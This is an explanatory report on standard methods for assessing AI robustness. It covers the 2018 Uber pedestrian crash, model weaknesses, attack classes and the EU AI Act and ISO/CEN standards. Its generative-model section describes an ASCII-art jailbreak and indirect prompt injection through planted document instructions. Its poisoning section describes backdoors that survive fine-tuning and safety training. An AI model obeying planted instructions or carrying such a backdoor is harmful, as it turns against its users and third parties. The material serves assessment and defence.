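# Assessing the robustness of AI models against their own failures and against attacks: standardised methods

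## What robustness means, how models fail and how they are attacked

The robustness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is its ability to maintain its level of performance under changed, rare or hostile conditions. Most AI systems in use rely on machine learning, in which developers fit a mathematical model to many examples rather than write rules for recognising a pedestrian or a fraudulent payment. Such a model tends to work well on inputs that resemble the examples, but rain on a camera lens, an unfamiliar vehicle or a person who profits from an error can produce inputs that do not. Good laboratory results are weak evidence of how the model will perform on those inputs. Assessing robustness means deliberately creating such conditions and measuring how much the system's performance falls.

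### The 2018 crash in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An automated driving system that Uber was still developing had been in control of the car for about 19 minutes, with an operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the source of the timings here.

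Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, with the car at 44 miles per hour, and the software classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detected an unknown object, which the software classified as "other". The label then switched between "vehicle" and "other" until 2.7 seconds before impact. After that it changed to "bicycle", back to "other" and finally to "bicycle" with 1.2 seconds left, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

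The changing labels were dangerous because of how the surrounding software used them. The system predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a succession of new objects, some stationary and some travelling along the neighbouring lane, and until 1.5 seconds before impact none of them lay in the car's predicted path.

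The right label would have helped only partly. If the label stayed constant, the software could use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict that they would cross, but it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, states that the "system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". By the time the software registered an emergency, avoiding the collision required harder braking than the designers allowed. A built-in one-second pause, meant to suppress false alarms, used up most of the remaining time, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

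The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, since she had been looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Although the classifier was only one of several causes, the crash is a clear case of an intrinsic failure, meaning one that arises in ordinary operation without an attacker. The driving system reported no sensor or system fault during the trip. Uber's test fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times. Operators had occasionally met people crossing between intersections, and Uber's training prepared them for it, so staff knew of a hazard that the system's design did not account for.

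Uber afterwards changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. The company also ran the recorded sensor data through a later version and told the NTSB that this version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This was the developer's own test on a scene it already knew to be difficult, so it is little help in judging how the revised system would handle scenes nobody had anticipated.

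### How developers train and test a model

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large network has millions or billions of them. Classifiers are usually trained by supervised learning, in which developers collect examples and attach the correct answer, or label, to each. A training algorithm runs an example through the formula, computes the loss, a number that grows with the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this until the loss stops falling.

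Developers divide their data into training, validation and testing data. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems that the European standards bodies released for comment in May 2026, takes its definitions of these terms from EU law. Under these definitions, developers use training data to fit the model's parameters. They use validation data to evaluate the trained system and to tune settings that training does not fit, such as the size of the model. Testing data provide an independent evaluation that should confirm the expected performance before the system goes on the market. The separation matters because a model with enough parameters can reproduce its training answers almost from memory and still fail on new inputs, a fault called overfitting.

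A test set guards against overfitting but does much less to guard against unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a model classifies 9,700 of 10,000 test photographs correctly. We can say with 95% confidence that its accuracy in use lies within about 0.3 percentage points of 97%, but only if the test photographs are independent random draws from the images it will meet in use. Developers usually take the test set from the same collection as the training set, so both come from the same cameras, months and cities. A difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data met in use is called distribution shift. Randomly splitting one collection cannot reveal this shift, because the resulting training and test sets have essentially the same statistics.

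An average also hides rare cases. If ten of the 10,000 photographs show a person pushing a bicycle and the model gets all ten wrong, those errors lower its accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the developer still sees 97%. Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020), in *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, borrow a partial remedy from clinical trials, which is to validate the model again on data from another time and place and check that the examples include ambiguous cases as well as obvious ones. This widens the sample, but it cannot cover conditions for which no one has collected data.

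### Robustness beside accuracy, reliability and security

Accuracy is the share of correct answers over a stated set of inputs. Robustness compares performance across conditions. It is measured by testing a model with and without a perturbation, which is a specified change to an input or to operating conditions. The difference between the two results is the performance drop. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 80% in sunshine and 79% in fog is mediocre but robust to fog, while one that falls from 97% to 60% is accurate in sunshine but not robust to fog. Accuracy and robustness can also conflict. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that training a model to resist manipulated inputs usually lowers its accuracy on clean ones. Their report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues as AI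 100-2.

Reliability is a broader term than robustness. Hamon and colleagues use it for a model's capacity to avoid failure or malfunction, whether from unusual cases or malice, and they include poor performance under conditions that people consider normal. A model can therefore be unreliable without lacking robustness, because it performs its task badly under all conditions.

Security concerns adversaries, and many of its problems have nothing to do with whether a model's answers are correct. A diagnostic model might classify perfectly in every hospital and still let an outsider work out whose records it was trained on. A model on a well-guarded server with trusted users can still fail when it snows. Security and robustness overlap where an attacker causes errors. Vassilev and colleagues use "robustness" to mean withstanding attacks, while engineers who test cameras in the rain use it to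 mean withstanding rain, so a reader needs to know which of these the tests covered to interpret a claim that a system is robust.

A claim of robustness must also be limited to a domain of use, the described range of inputs and conditions for which the system is intended. Uber, for example, restricted its Arizona tests to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 miles per hour and weather without heavy rain or snow. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those the training data represent, and it can still fall within the domain of use. A pedestrian crossing a city street at night was well within the conditions that Uber permitted, whether or not the system's designers had provided for it. Intrinsic failures cause harm when the operator allows conditions that the system cannot handle.

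### Weaknesses that need no attacker

Gaps in the training data are the simplest weakness. Training determines the model's outputs near the examples and leaves them more or less to chance elsewhere. The model still returns an answer for any input in the right format and gives no error message.

A subtler weakness is that models can rely on accidental correlations. Learning algorithms are good at finding correlations in complex data, but Hamon and colleagues point out that there is no strong guarantee that these correspond to causes. If every training photograph of a snowplough also shows snow, the snow predicts the label as well as the plough does and may be easier to detect. Relying on either reduces the training loss equally. A test set from the same collection contains the same coincidence, so relying on snow raises the test score. The fault appears when the model is given a photograph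 of a snowplough without snow.

Models often fail to report low confidence on strange inputs, and a simple classifier for two classes shows why. It computes a score *s* and converts it into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Suppose the score equals a single measurement, and all training examples lie between −3 and 3 (the numbers are invented). At the edge of the data, where *s* = 3, the probability is about 0.95. At *s* = 10, far outside the training data, it is 0.99995. The classifier's confidence rises with distance from the border between the classes, and the formula has no term for distance from the training examples. Large networks compute more complicated scores, but most classifiers end in a similar step, which spreads a total probability of one over the available labels, even when the input is a photograph of something that none of them describes.

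Adding an "unknown" label does not by itself stop a system from making confident guesses. The Arizona system had such a label, but its software then assumed that the unknown object was standing still.

The last main weakness is sensitivity to small changes. Hamon and colleagues show a photograph of a school bus that a widely used image classifier labels correctly. After a change to the pixels that a person can hardly see, the classifier gives a wrong label with high confidence. This happens partly because images contain so many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of some 150,000, and shifts too small to notice in each can add up to a large shift in the output if they all push it the same way. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that models rely on patterns that predict the label well but have no meaning to a human viewer.

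Random noise rarely pushes all the numbers in an input in the harmful direction, but an adversary can search for that direction. An assessor can estimate how often weather causes failures. That kind of estimate does not measure robustness to attack, because an attacker may be able to produce at will a failure that chance would produce once in a million images. Tests against attacks therefore fix a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change to an input that the test allows in a stated measure of size. They count an input as safe only if every attack in the test fails on it.

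### What attackers want, know and can change

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, the claim that a model resists attack cannot be tested. Vassilev and colleagues provide a vocabulary for writing threat models, sorting attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their taxonomy excludes design flaws that cause failures without an adversary. It therefore does not cover the Arizona crash, and an assessor who used it as the only checklist would miss failures of this kind.

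For predictive systems, which classify or estimate, the taxonomy lists three goals an attacker may have. An attack on availability denies other users timely and reliable service, for instance by feeding a network inputs that take unusual amounts of computation. An attack on integrity makes the model produce the outputs the attacker wants. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model. What the attacker can do depends on what they have access to: some of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs the model receives in use, or only a public interface that answers queries.

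Attackers also differ in how much they know about a model, which is separate from what access they have. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers. Gray-box attacks lie in between, as when the attacker knows a network's design but not its parameters. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing with it shows how a system withstands a worst-case adversary and tests defences seriously. Their argument is supported by the many published defences that held against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence being tested, are one of these more demanding tests.

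Keeping a model's parameters secret protects it less than one might expect. Black-box methods exist for attackers who receive confidence scores and for those who receive only the final label, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, construct harmful inputs using full knowledge of it, and then use them on the target. This transfer often works because different models trained for the same task have partly similar boundaries between classes. Researchers evaded a commercial email filter from Proofpoint after training such a substitute. A developer who reports robustness from black-box tests alone should at least say how many queries the testers had and whether they tried transfer.

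Real attackers often use simpler methods than those studied in the literature. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make the model err. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none seems to have used an optimisation method. ID.me, an identity service for US state agencies, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps in the second half of 2020, including attempts with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. A test suite containing only invisible pixel changes would have missed most of these attacks.

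### The classes of attack, stage by stage

The draft standard from CEN-CENELEC groups attacks on AI systems into five classes, and they follow the life of a model fairly closely.

In data poisoning, the earliest attack in a model's development, the attacker plants or alters training data to change what the model learns. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that it updated from conversations with Twitter users, and withdrew it within a day, after users had fed it abusive material. A stealthier form of poisoning installs a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Such a model can perform normally on clean images, so an ordinary accuracy test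 will not find the backdoor.

Many developers fine-tune a model that someone else has trained, meaning they adjust it to their own task. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a useful model that contains a backdoor and waiting for others to build on it, an attack called poisoning of pre-trained components. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have built backdoors that persist through the later user's fine-tuning and even through additional safety training.

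Evasion attacks target a trained model with adversarial examples, which attackers usually compute by searching for the input change that most increases the model's error. Eykholt and colleagues created adversarial examples by putting black and white stickers on road signs, and designed the stickers to work under varied physical conditions.

Extraction attacks take information out of a model without changing its behaviour. Models tend to have a lower loss on their training examples, so an attacker who measures the loss on one person's record can guess whether it was in the training set. If the training set comes from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. Other attackers reconstruct the model from its answers, which gives them a white-box copy to use in further attacks.

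The remaining class, exploitation of model flaws, is the least well defined. Hamon and colleagues describe it as taking advantage of inherent weaknesses in the mathematics of learning, for example in an architecture known to be susceptible to noise. The NIST taxonomy has no class of that name. Inputs that drive up computing time arguably fit here, although NIST lists them under availability. An assessor covering this class should record which flaw of which architecture the test targets, because the class name doesn't identify either.

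### Generative models

Vassilev and colleagues give a separate taxonomy of attacks on systems that produce text, images or other content. It keeps availability, integrity and privacy as targets and adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker circumvents restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. The attacker is then often an ordinary user, and the victim may be a third party. In one such attack, a form of what practitioners call a jailbreak, the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of typed characters. Chatbots that refused requests containing the plain word supplied the harmful information when it was drawn this way.

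An attacker can also write instructions into a web page or company document that a language model may read while it works. This is called indirect prompt injection. It works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. Decades-old attacks on databases work in much the same way, passing commands through a web form along with a customer's name. If the system can also send messages or run programs, the planted sentence can trigger those actions.

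This edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues dates from March 2025, and NIST intends to revise it as attacks develop. Assessors who cite its identifiers, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, should first check the publication page, where NIST reports an error on the first page of the index of attacks.

The table pairs each class, with prompt injection added, with the weakness behind it and the kind of test that addresses it.

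| Attack | Stage | Weakness it exploits | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Parameters follow the examples, planted ones included | Checks of the data's origin; searches for triggers |
| Poisoning of pre-trained components | Before the developer's own training | Hidden behaviour can outlast fine-tuning | Inspection of the component; searches for triggers |
| Evasion | Use | Sensitivity to small or unusual changes | Adversarial testing, white-box and black-box |
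| Extraction of data or model | Use | Answers carry traces of examples and parameters | Confidentiality testing by attempted extraction |
| Exploitation of model flaws | Use | Weak points of a given architecture or learning method | Tests aimed at the named flaw |
| Prompt injection | Use | Instructions and data share one channel | Red-team testing, in which testers play the attacker |

Attackers can combine attacks from different rows of the table. To exploit a backdoor in a classifier, an attacker must poison the training data and later supply an input with the trigger. Stealing a model also makes evasion easier. The CEN-CENELEC draft therefore lists composite testing alongside the tests for single classes, and a system that passes every single-class test may still fail the composite one.

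## What the law and the standards ask for

Whoever tests a model has to decide which conditions to try and how large a performance drop to accept. A developer who makes both decisions alone has an interest in choosing mild conditions and generous limits. Laws and standards are meant to restrict these choices, but so far they have done so less than their number suggests. The binding rules contain no figures, and most of the documents that might supply a method are drafts, voluntary or both.

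### The 2020 proposal for standard methods

Hamon and colleagues gave an early outline of what such rules could contain in a report published by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The report is scientific advice, not Commission policy. They recommended standardised methods for assessing robustness, which would above all determine a model's "field of action", in effect the range over which people can rely on the model. This range depends on the training data, the type of mathematical model and the context of use, among other factors.

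The training data alone do not determine how a model behaves outside their range, as an invented example shows. Two models learn how electricity demand rises with temperature from the same records, none of which is above 30 °C. One is a straight-line formula, which predicts that demand will keep rising at the same rate up to 40 °C. The other is a decision tree, which sorts inputs into ranges and gives one answer for each, so its prediction for 40 °C is the same as for the hottest range in the records. At most one of these predictions can be right. Whether the difference matters depends on the context, namely whether temperatures reach 40 °C where the model is used and what consequences a wrong forecast would have.

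For certification, Hamon and colleagues proposed a risk assessment followed by extensive testing, with three aims:

- to identify the system's vulnerabilities and their possible effects on people, organisations, the economy and the environment;
- to consider the scope of the data and the edge cases in which the system could fail;
- to demonstrate performance on several datasets, including external ones that played no part in training.

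The last aim is the easiest to check, because an assessor can ask where a dataset came from. The other two are harder because nobody can show that a list of vulnerabilities or edge cases is complete. Hamon and colleagues acknowledged that testing cannot strictly guarantee that a system is safe from malicious actors, or even that it does what its designers intended. They wrote that the remaining risk should be weighed against the system's autonomy and the consequences of failure. In critical settings without a safe technical solution, they wanted a human to make the final decision.

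They also asked whether a certificate should expire. Some models keep learning from new data after release, and after a few updates they can behave very differently from the version the assessor tested.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, turned part of this programme into law. Its Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first group is systems with sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification and the screening of job applicants. The second is systems that are products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

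The first paragraph of *Article 15*, in the copy of the official text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance on all three throughout the system's life. The article does not specify what level is appropriate. Its second paragraph requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

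The most concrete duty concerns accuracy. According to the European Commission's summary in *Article 15*, providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name, must declare its accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. Article 15 does not require the same declaration for robustness, but Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of robustness for which the provider tested the system.

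The fourth paragraph deals with failures that occur without an attack. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, inside the system or in its surroundings, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers of systems that keep learning in use must also eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. For instance, a fraud detector that blocks payments gets no data on which of them were legitimate, so retraining it on its own decisions can reinforce its mistakes.

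The fifth paragraph, on cybersecurity, requires systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the five classes of attack already described, from data poisoning to the exploitation of model flaws. The words "where appropriate" leave much to the provider's judgement.

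None of this applies yet. A brief from the Joint Research Centre gave August 2026 as the start date, with a further year for systems under Annex I. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. The high-risk requirements, including Article 15, now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. According to the recitals, which set out the lawmakers' reasons, the late preparation of standards is one cause of a heavier burden on companies than expected.

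Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An older system can therefore remain in private use for years without meeting Article 15, and a buyer who wants evidence of its robustness will have to ask for it in the contract.

Article 15 does not apply directly to the sectors listed in Section B of Annex I, where the requirements are introduced through each sector's own legislation. Cars were in Section B from the start, so a driving system like the one in the Arizona crash would be subject to vehicle law first. The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B. It narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which excludes systems that only assist users or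 improve efficiency.

### How a standard gains legal weight

Harmonised standards give providers an easier way to prove compliance with Article 15 than arguing directly to an assessor that their level of robustness is appropriate. Once the EU's Official Journal cites these European standards, providers who follow them are presumed to conform with the law. An authority that doubts a system must then show why following the standard was not enough. Providers may still prove compliance in other ways.

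The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the high-risk requirements. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects. JTC 21, a joint committee of the two bodies, drafts the standards. National members then comment on each draft in a public enquiry and vote on it. The Commission can have a standard cited only after it is published.

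The process has run late from the beginning. The deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a presentation circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the exceptional measures that the boards of both bodies adopted in October 2025. The boards asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

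As of December 2026, providers have no harmonised standard on robustness to follow, because the project to write one began only in August. The table gives the latest recorded stage of each document, with the date of that stage where a draft may have advanced since.

| Document | Subject | Legal force | Latest stage on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems | Binding | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
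| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of methods for neural networks | None, informative only | Published 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for neural networks | Voluntary | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods for neural networks | Voluntary | Final draft, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI | Voluntary | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of high-risk systems | Voluntary; presumption of conformity if cited | Enquiry from May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
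| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Voluntary; presumption of conformity if cited | Project begun August 2026 |
| ETSI TR 104 066 | Security testing of AI | None, informative only | Published 2024 |
| AESIA guidelines | Practical help with the AI Act | None, guidance only | Published 2025 |

### The international documents

The most detailed material on robustness comes from ISO and IEC, the worldwide standards organisations, whose joint subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. By July 2026 the subcommittee had published 44 standards and had 48 in progress, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg. An ISO standard gives a presumption of conformity with EU law only if the European standards bodies adopt it and the Official Journal cites it. In the meantime, a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

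The 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview that ISO (2021) issued as a technical report. It introduces the concept, describes a typical assessment workflow and groups the available methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. A technical report contains no requirements, so there is nothing in Part 1 to comply with. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European document in December 2023, and it stayed informative.

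Part 2, published by ISO (2023), covers formal methods, which use mathematics to examine all inputs within a defined region instead of a sample of them. Such an analysis can prove that the stated property holds, find a counterexample, or reach no conclusion. Part 2 gives guidance on how to choose, apply and manage these methods.

Part 3 concerns statistical methods, which measure behaviour on samples. The text (ISO, 2025) dates from December 2025. BSI, the British standards body, issued it for comment on 2 February 2026 as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), and by June ISO had registered a final draft for formal approval, the last step before publication. Clause numbers and wording can change between a draft and the published standard, so anyone citing Part 3 should check which version they have.

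The December text opens with the seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement, and assigns work on robustness to each. It then sets out how an organisation should describe what it is testing, and ends with rules for choosing data. In between it presents five families of measurement:

- the performance drop between expected and altered conditions;
- targeted tests, which count how often a specific change, such as a typing error in a sentence, produces an unacceptable answer;
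- separability metrics, which estimate the smallest change that would alter a decision;
- statistical reliability engineering, which estimates the probability of a rare failure;
- curvature analysis, which examines the geometry of the model's outputs on the assumption that a simpler shape means a more robust model.

Only three of these can produce a pass or a fail. The draft advises using the methods it cites for separability and curvature only to compare models, not as absolute assessments. For the other three, the organisation must set a threshold before the assessment, "based on the task, domain, specific use case and context". The draft proposes no numbers.

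Part 3 is also uneven, with several pages of rules on the life cycle and datasets but only two sentences on measuring robustness to attack. It recommends counting errors under a fixed maximum perturbation and names a few techniques for creating the attacks. It does not explain how to choose that maximum or how to tell whether the attack was strong enough. Because these choices largely determine the result, an assessor who tests against attackers will need further guidance.

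The series is also limited to neural networks, as its title indicates. Many systems that score loan applicants or rank job candidates use decision trees or other models, which Part 3 does not cover. A provider can measure a performance drop in those models just as well, but doing so does not count as following the standard.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series, *Testing of AI*, has a broader scope, as its title is not limited to robustness or neural networks. Portail Qualité still listed it as in development in July 2026. The series is worth following, but few contracts could sensibly depend on it yet.

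### The European drafts

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the source of the five attack classes described earlier, is the European draft on attacks that is furthest along ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). It entered public enquiry in May 2026. The notice for Lithuania, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), lists a comment period there from 15 May to 14 July. The committee planned publication for 12 January 2027. The standard would give a presumption of conformity only after it was cited in the Official Journal.

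The draft supports the fifth paragraph of Article 15 and copies its structure. For each class of attack, it sets out measures of all five kinds, from prevention to control. It does not cover ordinary computer security, such as protecting the servers, or failures without an attacker, such as a camera system failing in fog.

Clause 11 sets out the testing requirements in about four pages. It starts with general requirements, the events in a system's life that trigger tests, and the types of test. It then covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, and the exploitation of models or algorithms. Adversarial testing has the most subdivisions, with separate headings for identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. The clause ends with composite and red-team testing and acceptance criteria.

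The draft's list of what to test is good, especially because it treats the attacker's knowledge as a separate subject. The draft covers generative models less fully. It has a short subclause on threats to them but no heading for them in the testing clause, where they would presumably fall under red-team testing.

The draft is looser than it first appears in two ways. It is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate, but a provider may use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable" if the technical documentation justifies them. It also defines an adversarial example narrowly, requiring a small perturbation. The cropped and masked images that got past the commercial phishing detector would hardly qualify. They do fit the draft's broader definition of model evasion, so an assessor should start the threat model from that term.

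A different series, prEN 18229, covers robustness where no attacker is involved, but the part that deals with it has changed, which can mislead anyone searching a catalogue. The May 2025 plan in *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project record kept by the German standards body DIN, put accuracy and robustness together in Part 2. The Commission's request had listed them separately, numbered 6 and 7 in StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21 prEN AI*. In August 2026 the committee gave each its own part, and DIN recorded Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness as projects begun on 4 August.

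Part 2 now deals with transparency. In a later record, DIN still used the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above an abstract about transparency, and offered a draft dated January 2027 under that title. Anyone who orders the draft to learn about robustness testing will probably receive a document about transparency.

The committee has finished some of its other work, including EN 18286, on quality management for the purposes of the AI Act, which Portail Qualité lists as published in 2026. A provider can therefore follow a European standard for organising its compliance, but there is not yet one for testing whether its product is robust.

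### Guidance, and the position outside Europe

Non-binding documents can fill some of the gap. In 2024 ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, published TR 104 066, *Security Testing of AI*. It surveys ways to test AI components for security and discusses how a tester can judge whether an output is wrong and when the tests are sufficient. Both judgements are harder for a learned model than for ordinary software, which usually has a specification to compare with. Like Part 1 of the ISO series, TR 104 066 is a technical report and contains no requirements.

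Spain's supervisory agency for AI, AESIA, has issued practical guidelines developed from a national trial in which companies applied the Act's requirements to their own systems. They include separate guides on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The guidelines are not binding, and following them gives no presumption of conformity, but they show how one of the authorities that will enforce the Act interprets Article 15.

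The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 15. Its general reference is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. The framework treats robustness as part of being valid and reliable, takes its definition from an ISO document, and leaves organisations to choose metrics and acceptable levels. Singapore's AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, is also voluntary but more practical, because it comes with software. Companies can use it to test certain kinds of model for fairness, explainability and robustness, answer questions about their processes and produce a report. AI Verify sets no pass mark either. The European approach differs from both mainly because it imposes a legal duty, and much less because of its technical precision.

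### General rules or rules for each context

Tamponi and colleagues (2025) find horizontal standards, which apply across all sectors, too vague for assessing robustness. They propose adding layers of requirements fitted to the context in which a system works.

To illustrate the complaint, suppose an image classifier scores 97% in clear weather and 91% in fog, a drop of six percentage points. A company with a threshold of five points fails the model, while a company with a threshold of ten passes it. Both results can be valid under the ISO draft, provided that each company set its threshold beforehand and justified it. A customer who is told only that the model "was assessed under ISO/IEC 24029-3" therefore learns that someone followed a procedure, but almost nothing about how well the model performs in fog.

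Hamon and colleagues had already warned that extending Europe's cybersecurity certification to AI would not be straightforward, because threats vary so much with the technology, the field of application and the context of use.

Another problem, according to Nolte and colleagues (2025), is that the Act's legal terms do not match those of machine-learning research. The text of Article 15 supports this. The ISO draft, like many researchers, counts resistance to adversarial examples as robustness, while the Act puts it under cybersecurity and reserves "robustness" for failures such as those in fog. An engineer's robustness report therefore has to meet the requirements of two paragraphs of the law and, eventually, of two European standards written by different working groups.

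The paragraph on cybersecurity may also not cover many jailbreaks, because it protects against unauthorised third parties and a jailbreak is often the work of a registered customer. One can argue that customers are not authorised to jailbreak a model, but a provider could argue the opposite. Researchers' definitions of "robustness" and "cybersecurity" would not settle the question.

Research papers mostly report on models, while the Act regulates whole systems. A system may be robust even though its classifier is not, for example if it detects fog reliably and hands control to a human in time. The ISO draft allows for this by accepting organisational measures. A system can also be less robust than its model, as the Arizona crash showed.

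The case for general standards is still strong. The same six-point drop is a nuisance in an app that sorts holiday pictures and could be fatal in a vehicle, so no committee could set one threshold for both, but it can standardise the procedure. If a company has to fix its threshold in advance and justify it, the company can't choose the threshold after seeing the result, and an assessor can challenge its reasoning. Many of the methods also apply across sectors. For example, a search for the pixel change that most increases a classifier's error works in much the same way on an X-ray as on a road sign.

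General rules also treat similar cases the same way. The recitals of the Omnibus justify the Act's horizontal rules as a way to give a consistent and high level of protection. Separate standards for every use would create more work for committees that have not delivered the general ones on time, and systems that belong to no sector might end up without a standard.

These arguments support having a general layer but do not show that it is enough, and Tamponi and colleagues need not reject them. The objection that no single number fits all uses is, if anything, a reason for someone to set a number for each use. If nobody else does, the provider will, and it has the most to gain from a lenient figure.

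EU law has already moved partly towards a layered approach. Under the Omnibus, the Commission can limit a requirement of the Act where a sector's product law offers equivalent protection. The EU also added a list of codes for the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems. These bodies must now state which technologies they are competent to assess, such as image and video, text, or generative AI. The codes match assessors to technologies but do not set how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

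The standards committees have also begun to divide their work by task. Portail Qualité lists two drafts on evaluating accuracy, the European prEN 18281 for computer-vision systems and the international ISO/IEC 23282 for systems that process language. Neither committee's list contains a counterpart for robustness, so the provider of a road-sign classifier or a chatbot still has to choose the perturbations, their strength and the threshold.

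## Writing the robustness claim before any test

Before testing starts, the developer should write a robustness claim that settles the choices laws and standards leave open. The claim should be specific enough that a test result could refute it. "The model is robust" is too vague, because if the model misreads a sign in fog, the developer can reply that "robust" referred to camera noise, or that fog so thick is rare.

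Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness with four elements: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a range of changes, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. In slightly simplified notation, their definition is:

*d*(*T*, *T*ₘ) ≤ α for every *m* in *D*

*T* is the target, for example accuracy in normal conditions, and *T*ₘ is the same quantity after someone sets the conditions to *m*. *D* is the range of changes, *d* measures the difference between *T* and *T*ₘ, and α is the tolerance. The difference must stay within the tolerance for every change in *D*. A classifier that loses one percentage point in thin fog and nine in thick fog loses five on average, but it exceeds a five-point tolerance in thick fog.

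A robustness claim needs seven parts: the domain of use, the property to preserve, the perturbation and its range, the threat model, the measure, the threshold, and the reason for the threshold. DIN SPEC 92001-2, a German specification on robustness (DIN, 2020), follows a similar order, putting criteria, threat models, and the likelihood and impact of failures before the evaluation.

### An invented road-sign classifier

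In this invented example, a company is developing a classifier that reads road signs so that a car can show them on its dashboard. The display informs the driver and does not control the car. A windscreen camera takes a photograph, other software cuts out the sign, and the classifier assigns the cut-out to one of 40 classes, such as "speed limit 50". Each cut-out is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, stored as 12,288 numbers between 0 and 255. The company trained the classifier on 40,000 of these images and kept another 5,000, all taken in clear weather, for testing. The classifier gets 4,850 of the 5,000 right, an accuracy of 97%.

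### Domain of use and property

The company describes its domain of use as signs from the 40 classes on public roads in one country, photographed in daylight by one model of camera from 10 to 60 metres away, in clear weather, rain, or fog with a visibility of at least 100 metres. It may have to narrow this description after comparing it with the training data.

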